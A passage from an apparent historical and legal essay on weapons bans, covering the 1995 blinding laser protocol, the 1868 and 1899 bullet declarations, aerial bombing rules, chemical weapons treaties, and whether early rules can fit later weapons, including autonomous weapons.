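Two portable weapons then came close to production. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited its ZM-87 "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes among the main applications, and Norinco claimed the weapon could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. The American weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), fitted on a rifle. The US Army described it as a way to disrupt enemy sights and sensors, but acknowledged that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks the news helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer assume that the weapons were decades away.

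In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. The Pentagon began a review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to urge support for a ban. On 31 August the government signed a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations.

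The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China, whose position nobody knew, said on the second day that it was ready to negotiate. The committee on lasers had only four half-day sessions, and a few of the most interested states settled the hardest wording among themselves. The conference adopted the ban as Protocol IV on 13 October but failed to agree on landmines, the subject governments had called it to address.

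### What states gave up, and what they kept

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. Most other military uses of lasers remain legal.

| Act | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind permanently, even if it has other functions | Banned |
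| Transferring such a weapon to a state or an armed group | Banned |
| Making or storing such a weapon | Allowed |
| Using a laser to measure distance or guide a bomb, and blinding someone by accident | Allowed, if the state takes feasible precautions |
| Aiming a laser at optical equipment | Allowed, but open to dispute if a person is looking through it |
| Using a dazzler, a laser meant to blind only for a short time | Allowed |
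| Using a laser to kill people or destroy equipment | Allowed |

Delegates argued at length over the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose. The Americans said the ban should cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC persuaded delegates to write the American reading into the text.

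The ICRC had wanted a simpler rule against blinding as a method of warfare, whatever weapon soldiers used, but several governments would accept only a ban on blinding with lasers. Even that worried Britain and the United States, which feared war crimes charges against soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The compromise, Article 2, requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever they use lasers, including training their troops.

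The largest gap concerns people using optical equipment. The ban protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses, but Article 3 exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser shone into binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the user. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen its wording to protect the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call blinding someone through binoculars incidental, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

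Even the definition of blindness was awkward. Delegates chose a score of 20/200 on a standard eye test, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. A laser specialist told them this test measures blurred vision, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a figure so they could establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

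Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require inspections, and the delegates had no time to negotiate them. The delegates also dropped a proposal, which India strongly supported, for members to consult one another about compliance problems. Protocol IV therefore has no verification. It could work only if states had little wish to cheat or feared the disgrace of being caught.

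### Three decades of compliance

As of March 2025, 111 of the 128 members of the CCW had joined Protocol IV, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* lists France and China as joining in 1998, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States in January 2009. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Myanmar have not joined the CCW itself.

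The United States complied with the ban long before joining it. It stopped the LCMS on 5 October 1995, while delegates were still negotiating. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had spent $23 million on the weapon and had planned to spend another $17 million. By 1996 Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its laser from sale. Human Rights Watch (1998) noted that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes, but warned that it seemed to be modifying others, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers.

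A dazzler can also blind permanently at close range. General Bengt Anderberg and the laser specialist Myron Wolbarsht thought it almost impossible to dazzle people in daylight without doing lasting damage. A state can call a weapon a dazzler and stay within the ban, and other states can't easily prove that it was designed to blind permanently.

Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) found that, twenty years after the ban, no member had violated it and no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published the same month, stated that nobody had produced one. This is true of full-scale production, but Norinco had shown a working product, and American forces had several prototypes and took two types, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them.

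Armies had probably blinded people with lasers before the ban, but not with lasers built for that purpose. Britain put dazzlers on warships in the early 1980s, and one reportedly disturbed the sight of pilots attacking a ship in the Falklands War. American military intelligence considered it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, possibly because troops had turned tank rangefinders on enemy soldiers. At least two American soldiers suffered laser burns to the retina during the Gulf War deployment, one while measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker with a rangefinder. Most of the injuries came from equipment that Protocol IV still allows.

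Governments still accuse one another of pointing lasers at crews. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a military-grade laser. In July 2025 Germany said that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at one of its aircraft over the Red Sea. China disputed both accounts, and neither government reported lasting blindness. Armies are also acquiring far more powerful lasers to burn through drones and rockets. One of these, Israel's Iron Beam, finished testing in September 2025. Protocol IV doesn't ban these weapons, since they aren't designed to blind, but members that use them must take precautions to protect people's sight.

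States have adopted the ban, and the public evidence suggests that they have complied with it. We don't know whether the ban would recover from a breach, because there has been no acknowledged breach.

### Would the ban have passed two years later?

The timing of the negotiations closely fits Renic's viability window. By 1995, governments had seen a sales leaflet for a blinding laser, but no army had yet issued the weapon to ordinary units.

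That might soon have changed under the American plans. The fifty prototypes were the first step in a $275 million programme for about 2,500 LCMS, and the next production decision was due in early 1997. If the conference had met after a decision to go ahead, the Americans might have refused to give the weapon up and blocked the ban.

In Vienna, the same governments, meeting in the same weeks under the same consensus rule, agreed on lasers and deadlocked on mines, so the diplomatic climate can't explain the difference. Timing might, because armies around the world had stocks of mines and almost none had blinding lasers. But armies also had more use for mines, so the comparison can't show whether timing or the weapon's usefulness mattered more.

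Timing mattered partly because armies feared the weapon would spread. The ICRC predicted that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at its 1991 meeting thought rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this reasoning helped convince armies that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons. The argument would have been weaker once many countries owned them.

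Horror at blinding also helped, but it was not enough by itself. One military psychiatrist told the ICRC that soldiers dread eye injuries more than any other, and campaigners stressed that the damage was permanent. But the horror of blindness was as obvious in 1986, when the proposal failed, as in 1995. American military lawyers were still arguing in 1994 that blinding enemy soldiers was lawful, since other lawful weapons could kill them. One objection, made in a Just Security article, is that treatments for blindness are improving, so a ban justified by the injury's permanence may lose that justification.

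### Did armies want the weapon?

If armies saw little use for blinding lasers, they would probably have kept a ban whenever it came. Human Rights Watch interviewed people involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited value. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. An LCMS would have cost $85,000 to $100,000, and its backpack was so heavy that the soldier carrying it could have carried nothing else. Soldiers firing such a laser couldn't easily tell whether the beam had hit. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Armies also had substitutes, including guided weapons against tanks and dazzlers for checkpoints. The ban was narrow and allowed every other use of lasers.

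Other evidence suggests that the military wanted these lasers. The Army had planned to buy 2,500 of them. The Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it most needed for close combat, and wanted it fully operational in 2002. An Army general thought many of the lasers would be "ideal" for peacekeeping and similar missions.

Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Pentagon was a neutral witness. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and its case was stronger if armies would lose little. Pentagon officials called the LCMS nearly worthless only after they had decided to cancel it. At the cancellation briefing, the department also gave a different reason, that Perry wanted the United States to lead by renouncing lasers intended to blind. *Optical warfare*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, includes a third explanation from the writer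 John Gresham, who blamed the public stigma of laser weapons.

The LCMS was arguably legal under the protocol that delegates were writing when the Pentagon cancelled it. The Army's lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind wouldn't affect it, and the exemption for optical equipment seemed to fit it. The wording of Article 1 therefore can't explain the cancellation. Either the weapon was poor or the stigma covered more weapons than the text did.

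Better evidence could separate these explanations. The most useful would be the Pentagon's internal review of mid-1995 and the services' assessments from before Human Rights Watch published its findings that May. If officers were already losing interest, the ban mostly formalized a decision that armies were making anyway. If they still wanted the weapon and civilians overruled them, the campaign and its timing deserve more credit. Norinco's order book would show whether foreign armies wanted to buy blinding lasers. States outside the protocol are another test because they are free to build them. If they could have done so cheaply and chose not to, the weapon's weakness is the more likely reason, although stigma may also restrain them.

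On the existing evidence, timing best explains why governments could agree in 1995, before a larger American purchase made agreement harder. The weapon's limited value explains the continued restraint at least as well as timing does, because an army with dazzlers, rangefinders and guided missiles gives up very little by obeying the ban. The ban is therefore weak evidence that an early rule could restrain a weapon armies badly want, and it may reflect the selection effect.

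### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

The disagreement over causes began to matter in practice in November 2015, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged CCW members to copy the laser ban for autonomous weapons. They pointed out that states had acted in 1995 on concerns that also applied to the new weapons, such as harm to civilians, the spread of weapons to terrorists and repressive governments, and doubts about existing law. Delegates had also worried that a ban would hold back useful technology, but armies kept improving laser guidance and surgeons began routinely using lasers to correct eyesight.

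Crootof, the legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth built on, answered that the two weapons had almost nothing in common. She combined her own study of past bans with Watts's and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, armies have another way to do the same job, the weapon's effects are well understood, and outsiders can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up and had other ways to do the same job.

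Crootof judged that autonomous weapons clearly met only one of the twelve conditions, an active civil society campaign. These weapons can react faster than any human and go where a person could not survive. Armies were already using some of them in 2015, and nobody agreed on where existing systems ended and "fully" autonomous ones began. An inspector would struggle to detect a violation, because a weapon's autonomy is hidden. Crootof still wanted regulation, through a new framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation, and she supported the call for a formal CCW expert group.

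Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that the greater danger made an early ban more urgent. Crootof found this beside the point, because the military potential that makes autonomous weapons dangerous also makes states unwilling to renounce them. Her argument is stronger if the question is whether a ban will pass, because an urgent need for a rule doesn't give states a reason to accept it.

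The argument about proliferation is the stronger reply. Autonomous weapons may also become cheap, and a leading army might prefer a world in which nobody has them to one in which everybody does. So far this argument has not persuaded enough of the leading powers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia refused to let the CCW's final document use the word "negotiate", and members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open. The consensus rule did not stop the laser ban in 1995, because the one government that openly opposed the ban had changed its policy three weeks before the conference began.

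## Can a rule written before a weapon is known still fit it later?

Delegates at Vienna in 1995 had a sales leaflet for the weapon they were banning. Earlier negotiators often knew much less, so critics such as Anderson and Waxman expect an early text to stop fitting the weapon. The oldest modern weapons rules offer a way to test this expectation, because weapons changed a great deal after states wrote those rules.

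### From exploding to expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hard surfaces, meant for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on soft surfaces, and so would explode inside a person, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Russia feared an expensive arms race and proposed that states renounce the bullet. Delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg in 1868 to discuss the proposal.

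The delegates knew they could foresee little about future weapons. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, reports that the British thought it unwise to regulate unknown developments, and that the Swedish delegation said "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The conference settled on a narrow ban on explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. But the delegates also wrote a broad principle into the preamble, condemning weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". They promised to reach a new understanding when science improved the armament of troops, according to the ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*.

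The 1868 declaration's ban on exploding bullets was too narrow to cover the dum-dum. British soldiers in India complained that their new small-calibre bullets passed through attackers without stopping them, so in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, altered the bullet to spread open in the body. When critics raised the matter in Parliament in 1898, the government answered that the dum-dum didn't explode and so didn't break the declaration. It had more trouble denying that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. The next year delegates at The Hague banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", and the preamble to the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* invokes the sentiments of the 1868 declaration. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban, and Britain accepted it in 1907.

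The 1899 ban on expanding bullets is the best case for the idea that lawyers can repair an early rule by analogy, but Sweden had already made the same analogy in 1874. It proposed extending the 1868 ban to soft lead bullets, which also spread on impact. The proposal failed because every army used lead and replacing it would have cost too much. By the 1890s armies had adopted smokeless powder, which needed bullets with a hard metal jacket, so most of them could give up expanding bullets at no cost. Trobec concludes that a ban became possible only then.

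Politics also helped bring about the ban. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, attribute it largely to a media spectacle about the wounds British troops inflicted in colonial wars. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, asks why anyone would single out one bullet in a world of deeply violent weapons. The surgeon Alexander Ogston raised a similar objection at the time, arguing that a bullet's damage comes mostly from its speed and weight, so all modern bullets were cruel. He also argued that the German experiment cited against the dum-dum had used a different bullet.

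### Whom the bullet rules protected

The 1868 ban applied only to wars among its parties, and it stopped binding them once an outsider joined in. Britain had insisted on limiting it to the parties, which left its army free to fire exploding bullets in the empire. Even if the delegates had foreseen the dum-dum and named it, Britain could have used it against Afghan or Sudanese fighters without breaking the declaration. The 1899 text had the same limit, although Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, still defended the bullet by arguing that colonial opponents kept charging after wounds that would stop a European soldier.

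The ban on expanding bullets outlived much of its political usefulness. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, hardly any British newspaper defended the bullet. The ICRC's lawyers now regard the ban as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck 2012, *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*). The United States disagrees and treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if their makers intend them to cause superfluous injury. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, its delegate in 1899, William Crozier, argued for a rule of that kind instead of a ban on one design.

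Coupland and Loye (2003) point out in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* that the ban depends on technical details of how a bullet is made. Even so, the ban has held well. They knew of allegations that armies had broken it, but of no proven case.

The 1868 ban fits later weapons less well. Its 400-gram limit also covers light cannon shells fired between aircraft and the 40-millimetre grenades that soldiers have fired from launchers since the Vietnam War. Armies adopted these weapons with little protest. According to Trobec, states and lawyers have since narrowed the rule to bullets designed to explode in a human body, and one textbook says the original clause has "no longer any practical importance". Percy and Renic describe the ban on exploding bullets as mostly unchallenged, which is true only of this narrower version. The preamble has remained more useful than the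 ban. Negotiators drew on its principle in 1899, and campaigners against blinding lasers appealed to it a century later.

### Bombing from the air

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons fit new technology better. In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, states renounced launching explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The text therefore already covered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

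The ban's weakness was that it expired after five years. Delegates agreed to that limit because they objected to balloons partly for their inaccuracy and expected something better soon. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives the ban's last day as 4 September 1905.

In 1907 some governments renewed the ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons until "the close of the Third Peace Conference" (FCDO 1910). The First World War prevented that conference, which was never held, so the renewal never formally expired. But it has bound few major powers. The UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* lists Britain and the United States, but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. Like the bullet rules, the ban applied only in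 wars among its parties, so it did not cover Italy's bombing of Libya in 1911 or either world war.

The 1907 conference also amended the rules of land warfare to forbid bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase delegates added to include attacks from the air. The word "undefended" suited an army outside a town, which could walk in if it met no resistance, but its meaning was much less clear for a city far behind the front with a few anti-aircraft guns. By 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

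In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have banned bombing intended to terrorise civilians, but governments never ratified them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Other governments refused, some because an air force could convert civilian aircraft into bombers. German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica in 1937, and in the Second World War British and American bombers burned whole cities in Germany and Japan. Treaty rules followed only in 1977, when Additional Protocol I banned attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians and attacks that treat a city's separate military targets as a single target.

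Percy and Renic argue that the failed rules still helped later law, because governments and courts kept referring to them. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France justified the raid by saying the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in its judgment on the atomic bombs.

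These examples show that the rules shaped how governments argued, and the 1977 ban on terror attacks closely resembles the 1923 wording. But the resemblance is better evidence for the 1923 rules than for the 1899 ban. The 1899 delegates banned dropping things from the air, an approach that governments later abandoned. The 1923 jurists had already seen air forces bomb cities, and they wrote about the purpose of an attack and the people it hit. Their rules also failed, but the wording resurfaced in 1977.

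### Vague words and general words

Some of these texts fitted new weapons better than others, and a recent experiment suggests why. In *Convergent Flexibility* (*International Organization*), Canfil (2026) argues that people who call a rule imprecise often confuse vagueness with generality. A vague rule has unclear limits, like a ban on "large" bombs, so each side can read it as it likes. A general rule covers a broad category, like a ban on all bombs, so anyone who wants an exception has to explain why a new weapon doesn't count as a bomb.

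He illustrates this with a rule about a park. A ban on horse-drawn carriages written in 1885 would not have kept out the first motor car a year later, but a ban on vehicles would have kept out both. Under international law, states may generally do what no rule forbids, so any new invention that a precise list omits is legal until someone changes the list.

Canfil tested the idea on 450 people with legal training. He recruited them through national security law societies at five American law schools. They included advanced students and practising lawyers from 62 countries, and about 41% had practised law. He presented the task as a writing contest, with about $25,000 in prizes for persuasive legal briefs, so that participants would take it seriously. The typical participant spent more than two hours on the task.

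Participants imagined that it was 2039 and that a treaty limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country had reached its limit and invented a new satellite. If the satellite counted as restricted, launching it would break the treaty. Canfil varied three features of the case and randomly assigned participants to the eight resulting versions.

| What varied | First version | Second version |
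|---|---|---|
| The satellite | Familiar: its path crosses itself, as those of earlier satellites do | Novel: it follows a path that never repeats, around the combined gravity of Earth, Sun and Moon |
| The treaty's definition | Precise, for example a satellite orbiting a "planetary barycenter" (a planet's centre of mass) | Imprecise, for example one orbiting a "gravitational centerpoint" |
| The client | A neutral registration office that wanted an unbiased answer | The government that invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it |

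Canfil combined each participant's verdict and their confidence in it into a seven-point scale from clearly permitted to clearly restricted. The precise text moved scores about 1.7 points towards restriction when the satellite was familiar, but an estimated 4.8 points towards permission when it was novel. Under the imprecise text, participants tended to judge both satellites restricted.

Participants who advised the inventing government were only about 0.3 points more permissive than those who advised the neutral office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two groups gave different reasons. Advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the treaty, while advisers to the government warned that a strained reading would damage its credibility.

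The experiment is strong evidence that precise definitions fit later weapons poorly. It is weaker evidence for Canfil's distinction between vague and general wording, because his imprecise treaty deliberately mixed two general clauses with two vague ones. He reasoned that if participants still agreed, generality must have outweighed vagueness. That is a fair inference, but he never tested a purely vague treaty, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse one would do.

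Hypothetical advice also leaves out much of what happens in governments. The contestants were trying to impress judges, who rewarded clarity and logic, but a minister may reward something else. No one's career or army depended on their answers. A real government can also choose lawyers who agree with it, or ignore its lawyers. Canfil acknowledges that agreeing on what a rule means doesn't guarantee obeying it, and notes that the Pentagon's three most senior lawyers are among the many US government lawyers who have resigned or lost their posts under President Trump. Finally, every country had ratified the imaginary treaty, which had no exit clause. The balloon ban's wording was general enough, but the ban failed because it expired and the main air powers didn't renew it, which couldn't happen in the experiment.

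### Tear gas and novichok

Canfil compares two treaties on chemical weapons to show that wording matters outside an experiment. The 1925 Geneva Protocol has fewer than 350 words and bans the use in war of poisonous "or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is about 200 pages long and includes lists of particular chemicals.

In March 1965 the world learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new, much stronger tear gases in combat. One of them, DM, could kill at least 1% to 2% of those exposed. American officials called the gases more humane than ordinary weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to prove the point. Allies still complained, and President Johnson restricted the army's authority to use them. The United States hadn't ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but Nixon's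 officials wanted to join it to gain influence over talks on a new treaty. Their 1969 review concluded that most opinion probably favoured reading the protocol to cover tear gas. Among America's allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the opposite view. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the protocol.

The protocol's general wording clearly put pressure on Washington, but the concession was smaller than Canfil suggests. American forces kept using tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam after 1965. Ford's order presented the renunciation as national policy, so the United States never had to accept the other countries' reading of the protocol. The order also kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, such as rescuing downed pilots. States settled the question in 1993, when the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly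 banned using riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

Canfil uses novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret, to show how a precise rule can fail. In March 2018 attackers used one to poison the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichok wasn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Canfil argues that other members therefore couldn't find Russia in breach, and that a general ban on nerve agents would have closed the loophole.

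But the convention already had a general ban. Its Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical that a state doesn't intend for a permitted purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. Using novichok to poison someone was therefore illegal in 2018. Russia denied responsibility and didn't argue that the poison was allowed because it was unlisted. The lists mainly determine which chemicals members must declare and open to routine inspection, and those rules didn't cover unlisted novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding families of chemicals that covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, while Russia's counterproposals covered only a handful of the same type. The revised lists took effect in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that wasn't on them.

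The Novichok case supports Canfil's advice better than his account of the convention does, because the general definition covered a chemical that its drafters hadn't listed, while the precise lists fell behind twice.

### What drafters can do

The convention's combination of a general ban and detailed lists is probably the best model for a weapon that negotiators can't yet describe. The ban should name the harm or the purpose, and inspectors can use the lists to know what to look for. Negotiators need an easy way to revise the lists, which will certainly become outdated. The 1899 rule on bullets similarly, in one sentence, banned bullets that expand and gave examples of designs after the words "such as".

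General wording is harder for governments to accept, however, because they can see that it might later restrict other weapons. Britain resisted a broad rule in 1868, and several governments refused the ICRC's broader rule against blinding in 1995. Canfil expects states that are confident of a lasting technological lead to prefer rules that go out of date, since their rivals must then ask for new ones. The wording most likely to make an early rule last may therefore also be the hardest to get the leading powers to sign.

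## Chemical weapons: a rule broken in 1915 and rebuilt afterwards

The 1899 declaration on gas used the kind of precise wording that becomes outdated, and the German army got around it in 1915. States agreed on a broader rule in 1925, after armies had used gas widely, and in 1993 they agreed to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. Because states have regulated gas at every stage, it is the hardest case for anyone who thinks early rules work best, late rules work best, or only the weapon matters.

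### A ban that delegates thought unimportant

In *Norms and Deterrence*, political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald find that delegates at The Hague accepted the ban on gas shells largely because they didn't expect it to matter. Mahan, the American delegate, objected that the harm was unproved and that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He saw no logic in sparing men from gas while navies remained free to torpedo a ship at midnight and drown hundreds.

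The declaration covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, and the German army avoided both conditions. In October 1914 it fired shells that held metal balls as well as an irritant powder, so gas was not their only purpose. On 22 April 1915 it used cylinders instead of projectiles, opening nearly 6,000 of them near Ypres and letting the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. The declaration's wording did not give Germany a complete legal defence, because the Hague rules on land warfare also banned poison in general terms.

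Besides relying on the declaration's wording, German officials argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. That argument attacked the reason for the ban, the kind of challenge that *International Norm Disputes* found most damaging to a norm. The damage lasted for the rest of the war. Britain released its own gas at Loos five months after the German attack, and both sides went on to fire millions of the gas shells that the declaration had banned. By its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone no later than 1917, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

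The usual estimate is that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the war, including about 90,000 deaths. It comes from a 1937 count by Augustin Prentiss, an officer in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. The Russian figures, which make up more than half of the deaths, are largely guesswork. Gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths. Among American soldiers, about 2% of gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by other weapons.

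Armies now had the evidence that Mahan had said was missing in 1899, but it did not settle the argument. Supporters of gas cited its low death rate to claim that it was humane. Senator David Reed told the US Senate that a ban would force American soldiers to stab and shell enemies they could otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed. This is a problem for the view that norms follow visible harm, because both sides could use the same casualties to support their case.

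### How the ban came back

According to Price and Tannenwald, the people who most wanted to keep gas helped to bring about the new ban. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies seeking protective tariffs and army gas departments trying to avoid closure after the war exaggerated what gas could do to a country that fell behind. Opponents of gas made the same frightening claims, so hardly anybody challenged them, although soldiers could defend themselves against gas better than against most other new weapons. The public concluded that governments should get rid of gas.

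At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban instead. He was ready to settle for less if other delegates resisted, but they didn't. They thought they were only repeating the 1899 declaration and the Versailles treaty, which had banned gas for Germany, and they knew the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but negotiators at Geneva in 1925 took their ban on gas directly from it.

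The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind if an enemy used gas first, and that the protocol bound them only towards other parties. In practice, it was a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

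Price and Tannenwald think that states would probably not have agreed on any ban between the wars without the 1899 declaration, because delegates accepted the later texts as a restatement of old law. This is better evidence than the history of bombing that a failed early rule can be valuable, since negotiators cited the 1899 rule at the time and resisted less because they believed it already existed. But the later ban also depended on luck. Gas might never have returned to the agenda, they write, without the scare that the gas lobby created.

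### Ethiopia and China

The protocol's first major test came in Ethiopia. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and later sprayed mustard gas, which burns skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Both countries had joined the protocol. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, but it lifted them in July 1936, days after Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to its assembly.

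Japan used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas against Chinese troops many times between 1937 and 1945. The Chinese had few masks and almost no gas of their own. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan continued, but neither Japan nor any Allied army started a gas war in the Pacific.

Price and Tannenwald connect both campaigns to the norm's origins. The 1899 declaration applied only to wars among its parties, and joining such agreements helped mark a state as "civilised". Italy defended its conduct by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve that status. Some observers expected gas to become routine after these campaigns, while others correctly thought a war among industrial powers would be different. The norm had taken hold among states that did not extend it to everyone else.

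### Why armies in Europe held back

From 1939 to 1945 the armies in Europe fired almost no gas at one another, apart from a few disputed incidents. They held back even though the major powers had large stocks and had abandoned most other limits, including those on bombing cities and sinking merchant ships without warning. The restraint covered only the battlefield, and the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers and gas vans.

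Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would use it on German cities. Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would use gas only in reply. Germany had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have, but in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. Ambros overestimated their progress, but his warning gave Hitler a reason not to use gas first.

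Price and Tannenwald ask why the threat of retaliation deterred the use of gas but not firebombing or submarine attacks, which armies also feared. They add that the United States did not use gas on Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated. But starting a gas war in the Pacific could have led Germany to start one in Europe, which weakens the example. In May 1945, after Germany surrendered, the American army chief, George Marshall, suggested using gas on Japanese holdouts.

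Price's explanation is **the taboo**. He argues that decades of law and public condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons, so that using it would have crossed a line that dropping a larger bomb did not. This explains why governments treated retaliation with gas as a special danger, and why armies had neglected to train for gas warfare, since legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming ordinary equipment. The best evidence against the taboo is how readily some leaders considered breaking it. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed. In July 1944, after German flying bombs had hit London, Churchill asked his staff to study gas "in cold blood" and dismissed moral objections as absurd.

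Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, attributes wartime restraint to **military culture** in his 1995 book *Cooperation under Fire*. He compared gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany had tried to limit before the war. He found that each service's established belief about how to win best predicted its restraint. The leaders of the Royal Air Force thought bombing was their service's purpose, and the German navy had built its submarine arm around sinking merchant ships. Neither country's army saw gas as part of its way of fighting. German officers planned for fast attacks, and gas slows an attacker, who has to wear a mask and cross contaminated ground.

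Legro's main strength is his comparison of submarines and gas. Nearly fifty states accepted detailed rules on submarines in the 1930s, so the existence of a rule cannot explain why navies broke theirs while armies kept the one on gas. He is weaker on why armies disliked gas. If officers disliked it partly because it was illegal and disreputable, the taboo influenced military planning through their culture. The Versailles treaty had also interrupted German work on gas, although the army held secret trials in the Soviet Union.

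Churchill's request shows all three influences. His planners advised that gas would slow the Allied advance and expose British cities to retaliation, and he dropped the idea, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The military objections decided the matter, which favours Legro's account and the fear of retaliation. But Price's account best explains why using gas was an exceptional question for the prime minister when commanders were by then routinely choosing which cities to burn.

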